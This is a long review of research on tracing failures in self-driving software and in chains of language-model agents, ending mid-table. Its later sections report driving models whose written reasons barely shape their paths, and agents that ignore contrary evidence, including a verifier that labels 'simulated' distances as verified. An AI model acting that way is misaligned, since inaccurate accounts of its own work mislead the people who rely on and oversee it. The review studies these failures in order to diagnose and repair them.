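The comparison in step 3 has to allow for small differences between runs. At each moment, ROCAS calculates roughly what share of the fields in a message differs between the runs. The first few seconds show the normal level of noise, and a statistical test finds when the difference rises well above it. ROCAS then works back from control to the component that changed earliest. It links a change in one component to a change in the next only if they are at most three seconds apart, so it can fail to trace an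 early error that stays hidden for longer.

Feng and colleagues took 184 failures that earlier studies had confirmed and kept the 144 that involved a collision or an emergency stop. They grouped these into 12 types, seven from Apollo and five from LAV. ROCAS found a trigger for every type and the known misconfiguration for ten. The other two types had no misconfiguration. In one, other vehicles hit a stationary Apollo car from the side or behind, and in the other, LAV had no possible route to its destination and left the road. Three Apollo types account for 116 of the 144 accidents, so the test set is less varied than the number of types suggests.

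Finding the component first cut the number of settings to search by an average of 85.8%. Without that step, a search of all the settings found nothing in 12 hours.

In one Apollo accident, the software treated a car moving at 0.98 metres a second as stationary because its threshold for movement was 0.99. The collision did not happen when the car moved at 1.2 metres a second or when the threshold was lowered to 0.5. As in Tempe, the software had detected a moving object and then predicted that it would stay still. In this case, though, ROCAS could identify the rule responsible because a single number controlled it.

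### What is enough for a crash, and what it needs

Removing one object at a time can miss a cause, just as correcting one component at a time can. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest, though either match would be enough to start the fire. The forest still burns if either arsonist is removed, so this test would identify neither as a cause.

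Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, avoid this by looking for sets of objects. They define two kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation is a set of objects that reproduces the failure when everything else is gone.
- A necessary explanation is a set of objects whose removal from the full scene stops the system from failing in the same way.

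Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. In the paper's example, a car on an obstacle course crashes into obstacle 6:

| Obstacles on the track | Result |
|---|---|
| All | Crash into 6 |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Same crash |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Same crash |
| All except 3 | Same crash |
| All except 1 and 3 | No crash into 6 |
| Only 1 and 3 | No crash into 6 |

Obstacles 1 and 3 behave like the arsonists, since either can help cause the crash if the other is missing. Together they form a necessary explanation, but even together they can't cause the crash without other factors. Removing obstacle 6 would obviously prevent the car from hitting it, so the researchers excluded that answer from their tests.

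The two kinds of explanation have different uses. An engineer can produce more examples of a rare failure by keeping a sufficient set in place and varying everything else, but needs a necessary set to prevent the failure.

Finding a necessary set can take many simulated drives. With 19 obstacles, one of which has to stay, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible sets to remove. An exhaustive search starts with the smallest sets and stops when one works. Yaacov and colleagues instead start with 50 random removals and use them to estimate each obstacle's "degree of responsibility". This is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains the obstacle, so an obstacle scores a half if that set is a pair. The program then removes obstacles in order of score until the failure disappears, and puts back any that it didn't need to remove.

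They tested this on 1,500 failing drives in two simulators, with neural networks driving the cars. The table gives the range across 15 kinds of track.

| Search | Simulation runs, 15 obstacles | Simulation runs, 19 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 159 to 761 | 286 to 3,169 |
| Guided by responsibility | 52 to 573 | 110 to 2,305 |

The guided search needed fewer runs on every track, though sometimes only slightly fewer. On one curved track with 19 obstacles, it took 324 runs instead of 340.

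Removing a necessary set always averts the original failure, because the program continues until that failure is averted. This assumes that the car wouldn't crash on an empty track. However, the original failure also counts as averted if the car avoids obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 9 instead.

A harder test was to avert the failure by moving the obstacles in a necessary set instead of removing them. With 400 runs per case, this worked every time in LiteRacer, the simpler simulator. Moving obstacles at random did too, so the success rate there isn't very informative. In MetaDrive, moving the obstacles in the necessary set worked in most cases, more often than either of two alternatives.

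The size of the changes is better evidence. On a long, narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.34 on the paper's distance scale, compared with 0.62 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from passing and failing drives, and 1.43 for random moves. Knowing which obstacles mattered led to smaller changes on nearly every track.

The basic definitions treat an obstacle as either present or absent. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) add distance, so the measure of responsibility depends on how far an obstacle would have to move to prevent the failure.

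In real traffic, removing one object can change how the others move, which breaks another assumption of this method. Shaw and colleagues describe how one car may be delaying another, so an engineer who deletes the first car also unintentionally changes when the second meets the self-driving car.

### Reading the recording with language models

Zheng and colleagues call their method HINT. In one of their examples, a real bug in Apollo kept the car behind a nearly stationary vehicle even though the car had room to overtake. The prediction code had wrongly forecast that the vehicle would get in the way. The fault was in a filter, within 29,000 lines of that code, that discarded likely paths, so later steps chose a wrong one.

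HINT first looks for the faulty component. Ordinary software turns the recording into a timeline, finds when the car crashed, broke a rule or got stuck, and draws the scene from above. A language model describes the scene in words, and HINT then proposes components that might be at fault. For each one, it runs a prepared check on the recording to see whether the component's outputs make sense given its inputs, the map and what later components did.

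The model then classifies an odd output as a cause of the failure, a result of an earlier error, compensation for an earlier error, or unrelated to the failure. This addresses the problem of late symptoms, because an abnormal plan isn't automatically treated as the planner's fault.

HINT then searches that component's code. One language-model agent reads only the design documents and describes what each step should do. Another reads only the code and describes what it does. HINT ranks functions by how much the two descriptions disagree. Separating the agents makes the intended behaviour less likely to influence how the second agent reads the code.

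The test set had 63 faults that the researchers inserted into Apollo and nine real bugs from its history. They compared HINT with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, which used the same language model and was run both with and without HINT's prepared checks. The table shows how often the faulty class, a unit of code that groups related functions, was among the top five suggestions.

| Method | Real bugs | Inserted faults |
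|---|---|---|
| HINT | 7 of 9 | 42 of 63 |
| Claude Code | 5 of 9 | 18 of 63 |
| Claude Code with HINT's checks | 4 of 9 | 35 of 63 |

A lead of two bugs out of nine could easily be luck, but the lead on inserted faults is more convincing. HINT also named the right component for eight of the nine real bugs, but for only three when the researchers removed the step that describes the scene. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models are better, so all these scores would probably be higher now.

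None of the 72 faults was in perception. Zheng and colleagues explain that including such faults would require perception failures they could reproduce and label reliably. HINT also assumes one main faulty component, and in the tests the failure followed the faulty behaviour by at most five seconds. Its mistakes mostly involved neighbouring components, especially when an earlier fault first became visible in planning or control. An unexplained recognition error could easily produce that pattern, so HINT's accuracy on such errors is unknown.

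In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied real incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks without re-running them. An investigation starts with a recording of several gigabytes and a short bug report. The time in the report may be several minutes off, and the person who filed it may have added a theory about the cause.

Ordinary software first selects the relevant data, and a language model condenses it into a timeline of the incident. Several language-model agents then analyze the incident separately, each with its own method, such as building a tree of possible causes or tracing calls through the code. Only one agent receives the theory of the person who reported the incident. The system merges similar explanations and ranks an explanation higher if several agents reached it.

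Seegers and colleagues tested it on 12 past incidents, using the code as it was just before each repair. Its top three explanations included the right file in ten cases and the right function in six, compared with eight and four for a single agent with the same model and tools. The median cost per incident was $8.69, against $0.94 for the single agent. They accept that a two-case lead may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

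One incident shows the reason for hiding the reporter's theory. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, a drop-off it was forbidden to drive onto. In some repeat runs, it drove onto the edge. The software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded the limit, the search switched off and the system no longer registered the edge. The reporter had seen the truck exceed the limit and blamed the speed control instead.

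All three of the single agent's explanations followed the reporter's theory, while in the larger system, an analyst that had not received the theory found the real cause. Discarding such theories would also have been a mistake, because in another incident, only the analyst that examined the reporter's theory found the explanation that both human experts gave full marks.

### What each method needs and returns

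| Method | Needs | Returns | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCAS (Feng and colleagues) | Simulator, message logs, adjustable settings | An object and a setting | Faults that no setting controls |
| Sufficient and necessary sets (Yaacov and colleagues) | Simulator | Sets of objects | Which component failed |
| HINT (Zheng and colleagues) | Recording, design documents, source code | A component and a ranked list of functions | Whether several components were at fault |
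| Heavy-vehicle system (Seegers and colleagues) | Bug report, recording, source code | A timeline, ranked explanations and code locations | Causes that left nothing unusual in the recording |

The search for sets of objects still works on an end-to-end network because it needs no access to the network's internals. ROCAS could find the object that triggered the accident, but there would be no separate component or setting for it to identify as the cause.

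No method in the table reliably finds the exact faulty lines, and Shaw and colleagues knew of no automated tool that did. They cite a study of driving-software bugs in which the average repair changed 104 lines. A short list of functions may therefore be more useful than a single suspicious line.

### A plausible diagnosis may not be the cause

A language model can write a convincing explanation of almost any failure, whether or not it has found the cause. The mining-truck study provides the most direct evidence of whether such explanations are right, because two of the company's engineers judged them against the actual repairs. One engineer accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine of the 12 cases, and the other did so in only four.

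In three cases HINT pointed to a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In another case both engineers accepted an explanation that named none of the right code, perhaps because the repair covered 17 files. Finding the right code therefore differs from understanding the failure, and HINT's scores measure only how well it finds the code.

Agreement between the analysts is weak evidence too. They use the same language model and start from the same timeline, so they can make the same mistake. Only one analyst found the real cause of the ramp incident, and the system ranked that analyst's explanation third.

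Re-running the accident gives stronger evidence, but it doesn't settle the cause either. In another LAV failure, the car stopped because it responded to the wrong traffic light. ROCAS identified the braking threshold as the misconfiguration because raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 prevented the stop. That result is correct, but the car had still misidentified the light that applied to it. With a threshold of 0.9, it might also fail to brake for a real red light when the network's confidence was only 80%.

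Feng and colleagues tested their changed settings on 200 more drives, and every change improved the success rate. But those drives were slight variations of the original accidents, so they provide little evidence about scenes where the car should stop. The researchers say that a person still has to examine how the software uses a setting, and that ROCAS can help tune settings but not fix them.

A better test of a diagnosis is whether it predicts something new. If the explanation of the ramp incident is right, a truck held just below the speed threshold should detect the edge every time, and one held just above it should miss the edge. Seegers and colleagues propose such simulations as future work. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which generates new test scenes from a known failure, likewise treats a language model's explanation as a candidate that may be incomplete or merely repeat the fault's label.

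Engineers could easily test the red truck this way by putting a blue truck in the same place, then a red van. If the braking estimate rose only for red vehicles, they would know that colour mattered, but not how the network had come to link red vehicles with braking.

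## Why the network misrecognised: what explanations of a single error can show

Suppose engineers have traced a failure to the score a detector gave a cyclist, which was 0.34 when it needed to be 0.35. They then want to know what in the image lowered the score, and whether the detector will miss other cyclists for the same reason.

### Can an explanation be both accurate and understandable?

Some recognition errors may have no good explanation. Yampolskiy (2019) argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that an advanced AI could not explain some of its decisions in a way that was both completely accurate and understandable. A large network's decision can depend on billions of weights, the numbers it learned in training. A list of all the weights would be accurate but would only copy the network, and any shorter explanation would leave out something that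 contributed to the decision.

His example is a lender's network that uses 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation of a refusal that cites only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that also played a part, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different.

He supports this with an argument from data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an exact explanation is a shortened version of the network and its input, some decisions have no exact explanation shorter than the network and input themselves.

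The arithmetic shows that such cases exist, but not that a missed cyclist is one of them. The argument also assumes that a good explanation would let someone reconstruct the whole decision process, which engineers rarely need. In the loan example, the lender could vary the other 98 facts over a realistic range. If the network refuses the loan every time, the two facts are enough to explain the refusal, even though they don't describe everything the network did.

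Yampolskiy's argument is mainly about superintelligent systems working in unrestricted domains, and he accepts that simple, narrow systems, such as a tic-tac-toe player, are explainable. A car's detector is somewhere between the two.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the argument a more precise form. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the network, and measures its complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation much simpler than the network must then give the wrong output for some inputs. For a smoothly varying function, the complexity needed to imitate it everywhere grows roughly as

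(L/δ)ᵈ

where L is how fast the output can change, δ is the error allowed and d is the number of input values. If L/δ is 10, two inputs give 100 and ten inputs give ten billion. A camera image has millions of inputs, although real street scenes make up a tiny part of all possible images, which makes the task easier.

Explaining the network's behaviour near one input can be much simpler than explaining all of its behaviour. If the cyclist's score can't change by more than 0.01 among very similar images, "the score is 0.34" is accurate to within 0.01 for all of them. That description technically answers Yampolskiy's dilemma, but it doesn't explain why the score is 0.34.

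Rao claims that explanations also stay short for wider neighbourhoods, but the proof appears to have a gap. It divides the neighbourhood into small regions and assumes that a short program can return the right value for each region without storing those values. The result is secure only for neighbourhoods small enough that a single value is sufficient. Engineers therefore have to find out by trying whether a useful explanation exists for a particular error.

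Engineers can repair a system once they understand an error well enough to find something worth changing. Yampolskiy also warns that if all we have is a black box, we can't understand the causes of failure or improve safety, which is too strong about safety. Nobody has publicly explained why the lidar labels in Tempe kept changing, but Uber could still stop each change from erasing the pedestrian's history. However, this kind of repair protects against only one consequence of the error, and the same error may cause harm in some other way.

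### Heat maps of one missed cyclist

A heat map colours the parts of an image according to how much they influenced the network's output. One simple way to make one is to cover a small patch, run the detector again and record the change in score:

influence of a patch = original score − score with the patch covered

Suppose covering the front wheel lowers the cyclist's score from 0.34 to 0.20. The wheel's influence is then 0.14, so it was raising the score. If covering a hedge behind the rider raises the score from 0.34 to 0.50, the hedge's influence is −0.16. For a missed object, the patches with negative influence are the most informative because they show what lowered its score.

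Another method calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. This needs far fewer runs of the network, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes.

Missed objects are hard to explain with either method, because the detector's final list has no entry for them. Engineers have to find the rejected candidate that best matched the cyclist and explain its score. If no candidate was a close match, they have to choose a location and ask why the network found nothing there.

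Like removing one object at a time, covering one patch at a time can miss a cause if another would have been enough by itself to produce the error. A grey square over the hedge also wouldn't appear on a real road, so the new score may be partly due to the square itself.

A heat map, also called a saliency map, can look convincing without depending on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the layers nearest the output, and made the maps again. Some methods' maps changed, as they should. But maps from a method called guided backpropagation looked much the same after the later layers had become random, even though the network could no longer recognise anything. Such a map may mostly trace the edges in the photograph, so someone who sees the outline of a bicycle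 in it may be wrong to assume that the network used that outline.

In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps could do well on the test, because noise also changes when the weights do. They argued against using it as the main way to choose between methods. For the cyclist, a more direct check would be to trim the hedge in the image, or photograph another rider in front of the same hedge, and see whether the network's score changes as the map implies.

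### The smallest change that corrects the label

Engineers can also ask what minimal change to the image would have made the detector keep the cyclist. In symbols, they look for the smallest change c such that

score(image + c) ≥ 0.35

This is a counterfactual explanation applied to the network's input. Investigators can test it by running the altered image through the network and checking whether the cyclist returns to the list of detected objects.

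The smallest change is usually meaningless to a person. Suppose the cyclist covers 10,000 pixels, and changing any one of them across its full range of brightness would move the score by 0.001. Changing every pixel by a thousandth of that range, in whichever direction raises the score, adds 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.01. This is enough to reach 0.35, but nobody could see the difference in the image.

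Engineers can restrict the search to meaningful changes, such as a brighter jacket, a higher sun or no hedge, but the answer then depends on which changes they allowed. If a score is only 0.01 below the threshold, dozens of different changes could raise it far enough. Engineers would learn more from the case of a cyclist who scored 0.05, since few ordinary changes would be sufficient.

### Looking inside the network

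The methods described so far change the input and watch the output. Engineers can also examine the values the network calculates in between, often called its internal features. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from those values whether, say, a cyclist is present.

If a probe finds the cyclist in the early layers but not in the later ones, the network probably lost the information between those layers. If the probe also finds the cyclist in the last layer, the information was still present but the network used it poorly, which requires a different repair.

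A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. The probe is trained separately and may pick up a pattern that has no effect on the detector's score. To test whether the network uses a feature, engineers have to change that feature and see whether the output changes, as researchers have done with a driving network described below.

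### A monitor that gives its reasons

These methods can help a car on the road only if somebody has already found the error. Another approach is to collect many errors and describe the conditions in which they cluster. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that does this with rules people can read.

They ran YOLOv5, a widely used camera-based detector, on labelled photographs from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. For each photograph they recorded whether the detector missed anything, along with the weather, the type of road, the time of day and measures such as brightness, contrast and blur. The monitor learned from 6,127 photographs and grouped them into ten clusters of similar conditions. It rated the detector reliable in eight clusters and unreliable in two:

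- Clear nights on city streets, with very low brightness and contrast.
- Overcast days on city streets, with middling brightness.

The rules are "fuzzy", meaning a photograph can belong to a cluster to a greater or lesser degree. A person can check each cluster by looking at a typical photograph, and engineers can exclude the two bad clusters from the conditions in which the car may drive itself.

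The first cluster makes sense, but the second is harder to interpret, because the monitor rated snowy days on city streets reliable. Perhaps the overcast streets were busier. A photograph with more cars gives the detector more chances to miss one, and the number of cars wasn't among the recorded conditions.

Salvi and colleagues then compared their monitor with others on new photographs, after excluding the two bad clusters. The table gives percentages of all the photographs tested.

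| Monitor | Missed objects it warned about | Missed objects it let through | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely raised a false alarm, but mainly because it rarely warned. It caught about 4% of the photographs in which the detector had missed something. When it did warn, it was right about 55% of the time, compared with 46% for random guesses, so the rules contain some information, but not much.

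The monitor caught none of the more dangerous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. There were only about a dozen such errors, so this is a small test. The neural network caught most of them, but it also gave false alarms on 77% of the photographs.

These results don't support the claim in the abstract that the monitor increased safety more than its rivals. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to having already excluded the bad conditions, which left little to improve. But the detector still missed something in about 40% of the remaining photographs. (The first two columns should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, and they range from 40% to 47%, so the comparison may not have been entirely like for like.)

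The monitor predicts when errors are likely but doesn't explain any particular error. The description "a dark city street at night" fits thousands of photographs in which the detector found every car, as well as those in which it missed at least one.

### A stop sign that disappears at ten metres

A cluster of conditions is a coarse description, because a detector's output can change completely within one scene. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured this in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026). They drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph and ran five detectors on its camera images. At each distance they averaged the five confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero, and calculated how much the detectors disagreed.

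The target was an average of at least 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the distance it needed to stop comfortably on a dry road. The first set of tests covered 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and objects blocking the sign. A second set added 1,056 harsher ones.

Many of the scenes caused no difficulty. Fog and a low sun impaired recognition more than the other weather conditions, and partly hidden signs delayed it. When a parked ambulance covered part of the sign in clear weather, the average was still near zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only within 13.55 metres.

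Confidence didn't always rise as the car approached. On a rainy night, average confidence climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to 0.55 three metres later. In another test in good light, the researchers altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture. The average started at about 0.65, dropped to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, rose to 0.70, then fell to 0.42 before it settled.

The same thing happened with a real car and a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the five detectors' average confidence stayed above 0.75 from about 28 metres to 12. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered by about 7 metres, just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 metres. An average of 0.15 could mean that one detector identified the sign with fairly high confidence and the other four no longer detected it.

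Disagreement between detectors can warn of an error, but all of them can also make the same error. In a second real test, at 25 mph, none of the five detected the stop sign at the stopping distance. All five were trained on the same set of photographs, so they may well tend to miss the same things.

The study comes closer to explaining errors than the monitor does, because the simulator can change one condition and keep the rest fixed. If the sign is recognised in time without the ambulance and too late with it, the ambulance caused the delay. This counterfactual identifies the cause but doesn't show what happened inside the network. It can't explain the sudden drop at 10 metres, because the person was in front of the sign both before and after the drop. Vassilev and colleagues didn't examine what changed inside the detectors.

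The numbers also don't show how a complete car would perform, because the detectors had not been trained on the simulator's images and had no tracker, which might have retained the sign when detection briefly failed. However, the researchers used the dry-road stopping distance in rain too. Their formula gives about 51 metres for a wet road, so some of the rainy scenes were worse than they appear.

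### Sorting the failures of a single network

Everything so far depends on having a separate detector whose output engineers can check. A system trained as a single network may have no messages between stages for them to replace. *CorrectAD*, by Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), instead uses another AI model to diagnose failures from the outside, then trains the driving network on similar scenes.

The process starts with a planned path that would collide with something in a recorded drive. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, receives the views from six cameras with the network's output drawn on them. It judges whether the cause was in the foreground, the background or the weather, and keeps a category if its confidence is high enough. It then describes the cause in a sentence and turns that into a request for training data, such as dimly lit roads with faint markings. A video generator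 produces matching new scenes.

The three categories came from a small sample of 27 failures. Experts wrote reasons for the failures, software grouped the keywords into three clusters, and GPT-4o named the clusters. "Foreground" covers anything from a pedestrian to a parked lorry, so the label gives very little information about what the network got wrong.

The written causes are more specific, but not necessarily true. In one rainy scene, the experts and GPT-4o both blamed a slippery road. But the test counted a failure when the planned path came too close to another object's recorded position. The car never drove that path, so slipping tyres couldn't have caused the failure. GPT-4o's answers were closer to the experts' when it worked in steps, but this measures agreement with people who were also guessing from the pictures.

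Retraining cut the collision rate of UniAD, a driving network, from 0.31% to 0.19% on the public nuScenes data. The rate stayed at 0.31% with the generated videos but no diagnosis, and was 0.29% with the diagnosis but no generated videos. So a doubtful explanation can still lead to a useful repair, probably because a request for "rainy roads with poor visibility" produces the right kind of scene even if slipping had nothing to do with the failure.

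The size of the improvement is less clear. Ma and colleagues report correcting 62.5% of failures. But they count 22 failures at the start and 14 after three rounds of retraining, four of them new, so at most 12 of the original 22, or 55%, were corrected. In the last round, ten of the previous 16 failures remained. That is exactly 62.5%, so the reported figure may be the share *not* corrected.

### Do a driving model's written reasons explain its driving?

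Some newer driving networks generate explanations for their driving. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then produces a path. Investigators could rely on that sentence to explain the path only if it gave the real reason for it.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of such models with different information missing, using about 50,000 examples from real drives. Removing the written reasoning hardly changed the planning scores, but removing the car's speed, past movement and route lowered them a lot. The drop is partly expected, since no driver could plan well without knowing the route or the speed. More surprisingly, a model with no camera images and no reasoning planned at least as well as one that had everything. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning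 is a by-product of training and doesn't produce the plan.

Their method compares models that had different training, so it can't show whether a particular model's path depends on the reasoning it writes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning written by each of four trained models, then had the model produce a path from the edited version. For example, "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" might become an instruction to nudge right.

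A model might react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each sentence without changing its meaning. The effect of meaning is then

effect = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

Changing the meaning moved the paths much less than blanking out the cameras did, across models and test sets. Another test erased objects that the models had named as reasons, to see whether the words and the path changed together. Overall, the tests showed only a weak link between what the models wrote and how they drove.

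A related framework, *CARE-Drive* (2026), gives a model human reasons, such as safety or the law on overtaking a cyclist, and tests whether the model's decisions respond to them.

A sentence in the log is therefore weak evidence of why the car acted as it did. The car can log "Stopping for the pedestrian" when a pedestrian is there, and then stop, even if the pedestrian had little influence on its decision.

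### An obstacle the network registered and drove into

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, traced a failure inside one of these models, Alpamayo-1.5. They placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in a simulator, and 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into it. They tested three explanations, including the most obvious one, that the network had failed to recognise the obstacle.

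| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network didn't register the obstacle | Use a probe to look for it in the internal features | The probe found it almost every time |
| The network couldn't produce a safe path | Push the path away from the obstacle as the network generates it | Paths that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5% |
| The obstacle had too little influence on the path | Change one input at a time | The car's recent speed mattered far more than the cameras |

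Given one scene with the obstacle and an otherwise identical one without it, the probe would rank them correctly 99.8% of the time. Yet in every test scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, planned paths still ran into it. Many of those paths included braking, but it came too late.

The written reasoning didn't help. When the researchers turned a stopped car sideways, 8 metres ahead, the share of sentences calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%. The planned distance grew by 0.41 metres. (Turning the car also changed the image, so this isn't a pure test of the words.)

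Removing the car's recent speed changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a faster car covers more ground in the next few seconds whatever is ahead. On real recordings too, the planned distance followed speed much more closely than it followed the distance to the nearest obstacle. But most of those obstacles were cars parked at the kerb, which a good driver wouldn't have braked for either, so the simulated obstacles in the lane are much better evidence.

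The failure persisted when the model could keep receiving new observations and replanning. In 24 scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle ahead, it slowed by about 2 metres a second more than it otherwise would have, but still hit the vehicle in 13. Ordinary tests on recorded drives would rarely reveal this failure, because human drivers seldom head towards a stationary obstacle in their lane without braking.

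The repair works while the network is generating a path. Such a network starts from random numbers and adjusts them in many small steps until they form a path. Cercola and colleagues added a term to each step:

next version = current version + network's adjustment − push towards the obstacle's position

The last term grows as the path becomes more dangerous, so subtracting it moves the path away from danger. The network's weights stayed the same. With the term subtracted, the car did not hit the stopped vehicle in any of the 24 scenes.

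The researchers supplied the correct position of the obstacle at the point where the network seemed to be ignoring it, much as engineers replace a message in a pipeline with an ideal substitute. Counterfactual tests are therefore possible on a single network, although it is harder to take apart than a pipeline.

A real car wouldn't know the obstacle's exact position, so the researchers also tried using a probe to read it from the network's internal features. At sites the probe had not seen before, this reduced the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% using the exact position. It didn't make the car stop short on clear roads. It is still unclear whether the probe would recognise hazards as well in surroundings that look very different.

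The explanation is partial because it doesn't identify what in the training left the obstacle with so little influence, though the rarity of such scenes in human driving is an obvious possible cause. It was still enough for a repair because it showed that the network already contained information about the obstacle. If the network's internal features had failed to represent a cyclist at all, that error would need a different repair.

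## Tracing failures through chains of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as a web search or a mouse click, reads the result and chooses again. Developers often connect several agents in a chain, so that one reads, another plans and a third acts. The chain resembles a driving pipeline, except that every stage is learned and the messages between stages are in ordinary language.

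Suppose a company uses three agents to keep 40 boxes of paper in stock. The stock page shows 40 boxes, but the browser also gives the first agent a text version of the page, captured just before someone recorded a delivery, which still shows 4.

| Agent | Receives | Writes | A check that would catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Screenshot showing 40, page text saying 4 | "4 boxes left" | Compare the screenshot with the text |
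| Planner | "4 boxes left" | "Stock is critically low. Order 36." | Look up recent deliveries |
| Buyer | "Stock is critically low. Order 36." | "Ordered 36 boxes to bring stock back to 40" | Open the stock page again before ordering |

The error looks better supported with each message. The planner only rewords the number as "critically low", which sounds like a new judgement. The buyer's arithmetic is correct, and once the supplier confirms the order, the log looks like a record of a successful order. A fourth agent reviewing the three messages would find that they agree, although all three depend on a single reading. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which agents treat each other's outputs as premises, reinforce claims by repeating them, and store and reuse unverified claims.

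### How far a misreading travels

The reader's mistake is realistic. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a screenshot of a web page and a text version of the page with one value changed. From the screenshot alone, the models read the value correctly 85% to 93% of the time. When they also had the altered text, they gave the false value in 30% to 75% of the cases they had read correctly from the screenshot. People given both sources gave the false value 3% of the time.

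The researchers also collected 42 cases from live websites in which a clock, price ticker or counter had changed between the text capture and the screenshot. Four open models followed the outdated text in 38% to 88% of these cases.

To measure the effect on later steps, the researchers made the text false only at the first step of simple web tasks and kept it truthful after that. Agents often recovered in tasks that needed one step, but in tasks that needed two or more, agents that followed the false text at the first step failed at least 97% of the time. The models were fairly small and had at most six clicks per task, so stronger agents with more clicks may recover more often. Still, the result shows that correct information later on isn't always enough to undo an early error.

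Telling the agents to trust the screenshot barely reduced the wrong clicks. A check that compared the chosen button with its picture, and blocked the click if they didn't match, prevented many wrong clicks but left the tasks unfinished. The best check also searched the screen for the right button. It cut the error rate from nearly 100% to between 56% and 75%, but required about two extra model queries per action.

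*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In ten runs, it began when an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. These errors travelled a median of 8.5 steps before the failure showed, compared with 5 steps for facts that an agent had made up, though ten runs are too few to make much of the difference.

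In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the evidence, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Even when something flagged a problem, no response fully removed the error. Typically an agent made a new plan based on the same false belief, much as the planner above might look for a cheaper supplier without questioning the 4. A useful check therefore has to go back to the original evidence, such as the screenshot. (A language model did the analysis in this study, and nobody has yet compared its records with a second, human set.)

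### The first benchmark

In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, the first benchmark for finding which agent and step were responsible for a failure. It contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web browsing, file reading or calculation. Of these, 126 are short runs by teams of agents that software assembled automatically. The other 58 are longer runs by Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an "orchestrator" agent directs a web surfer, a file reader, a programmer and a terminal.

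Experts read each log and recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. Who&When defines the decisive step by a counterfactual:

decisive step = the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success

The replacement tests on driving systems use the same idea, but here the experts read the log and judged what would have happened, instead of correcting the step and re-running the agents.

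The researchers then compared three ways of using a language model to investigate failures: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the decisive error, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for identifying the exact step, at 14.2%. These averages cover runs with and without the correct answer to the question supplied.

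### Accuracy in 2026

Those figures are out of date. *AgenTracer*, a small model trained on failures with known causes, made the first large gains, beating much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%. General models have since improved a great deal too. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several 2026 models on the same benchmark.

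| Runs | Best step accuracy reported in 2025 | Best step accuracy in 2026 | Best agent accuracy in 2026 |
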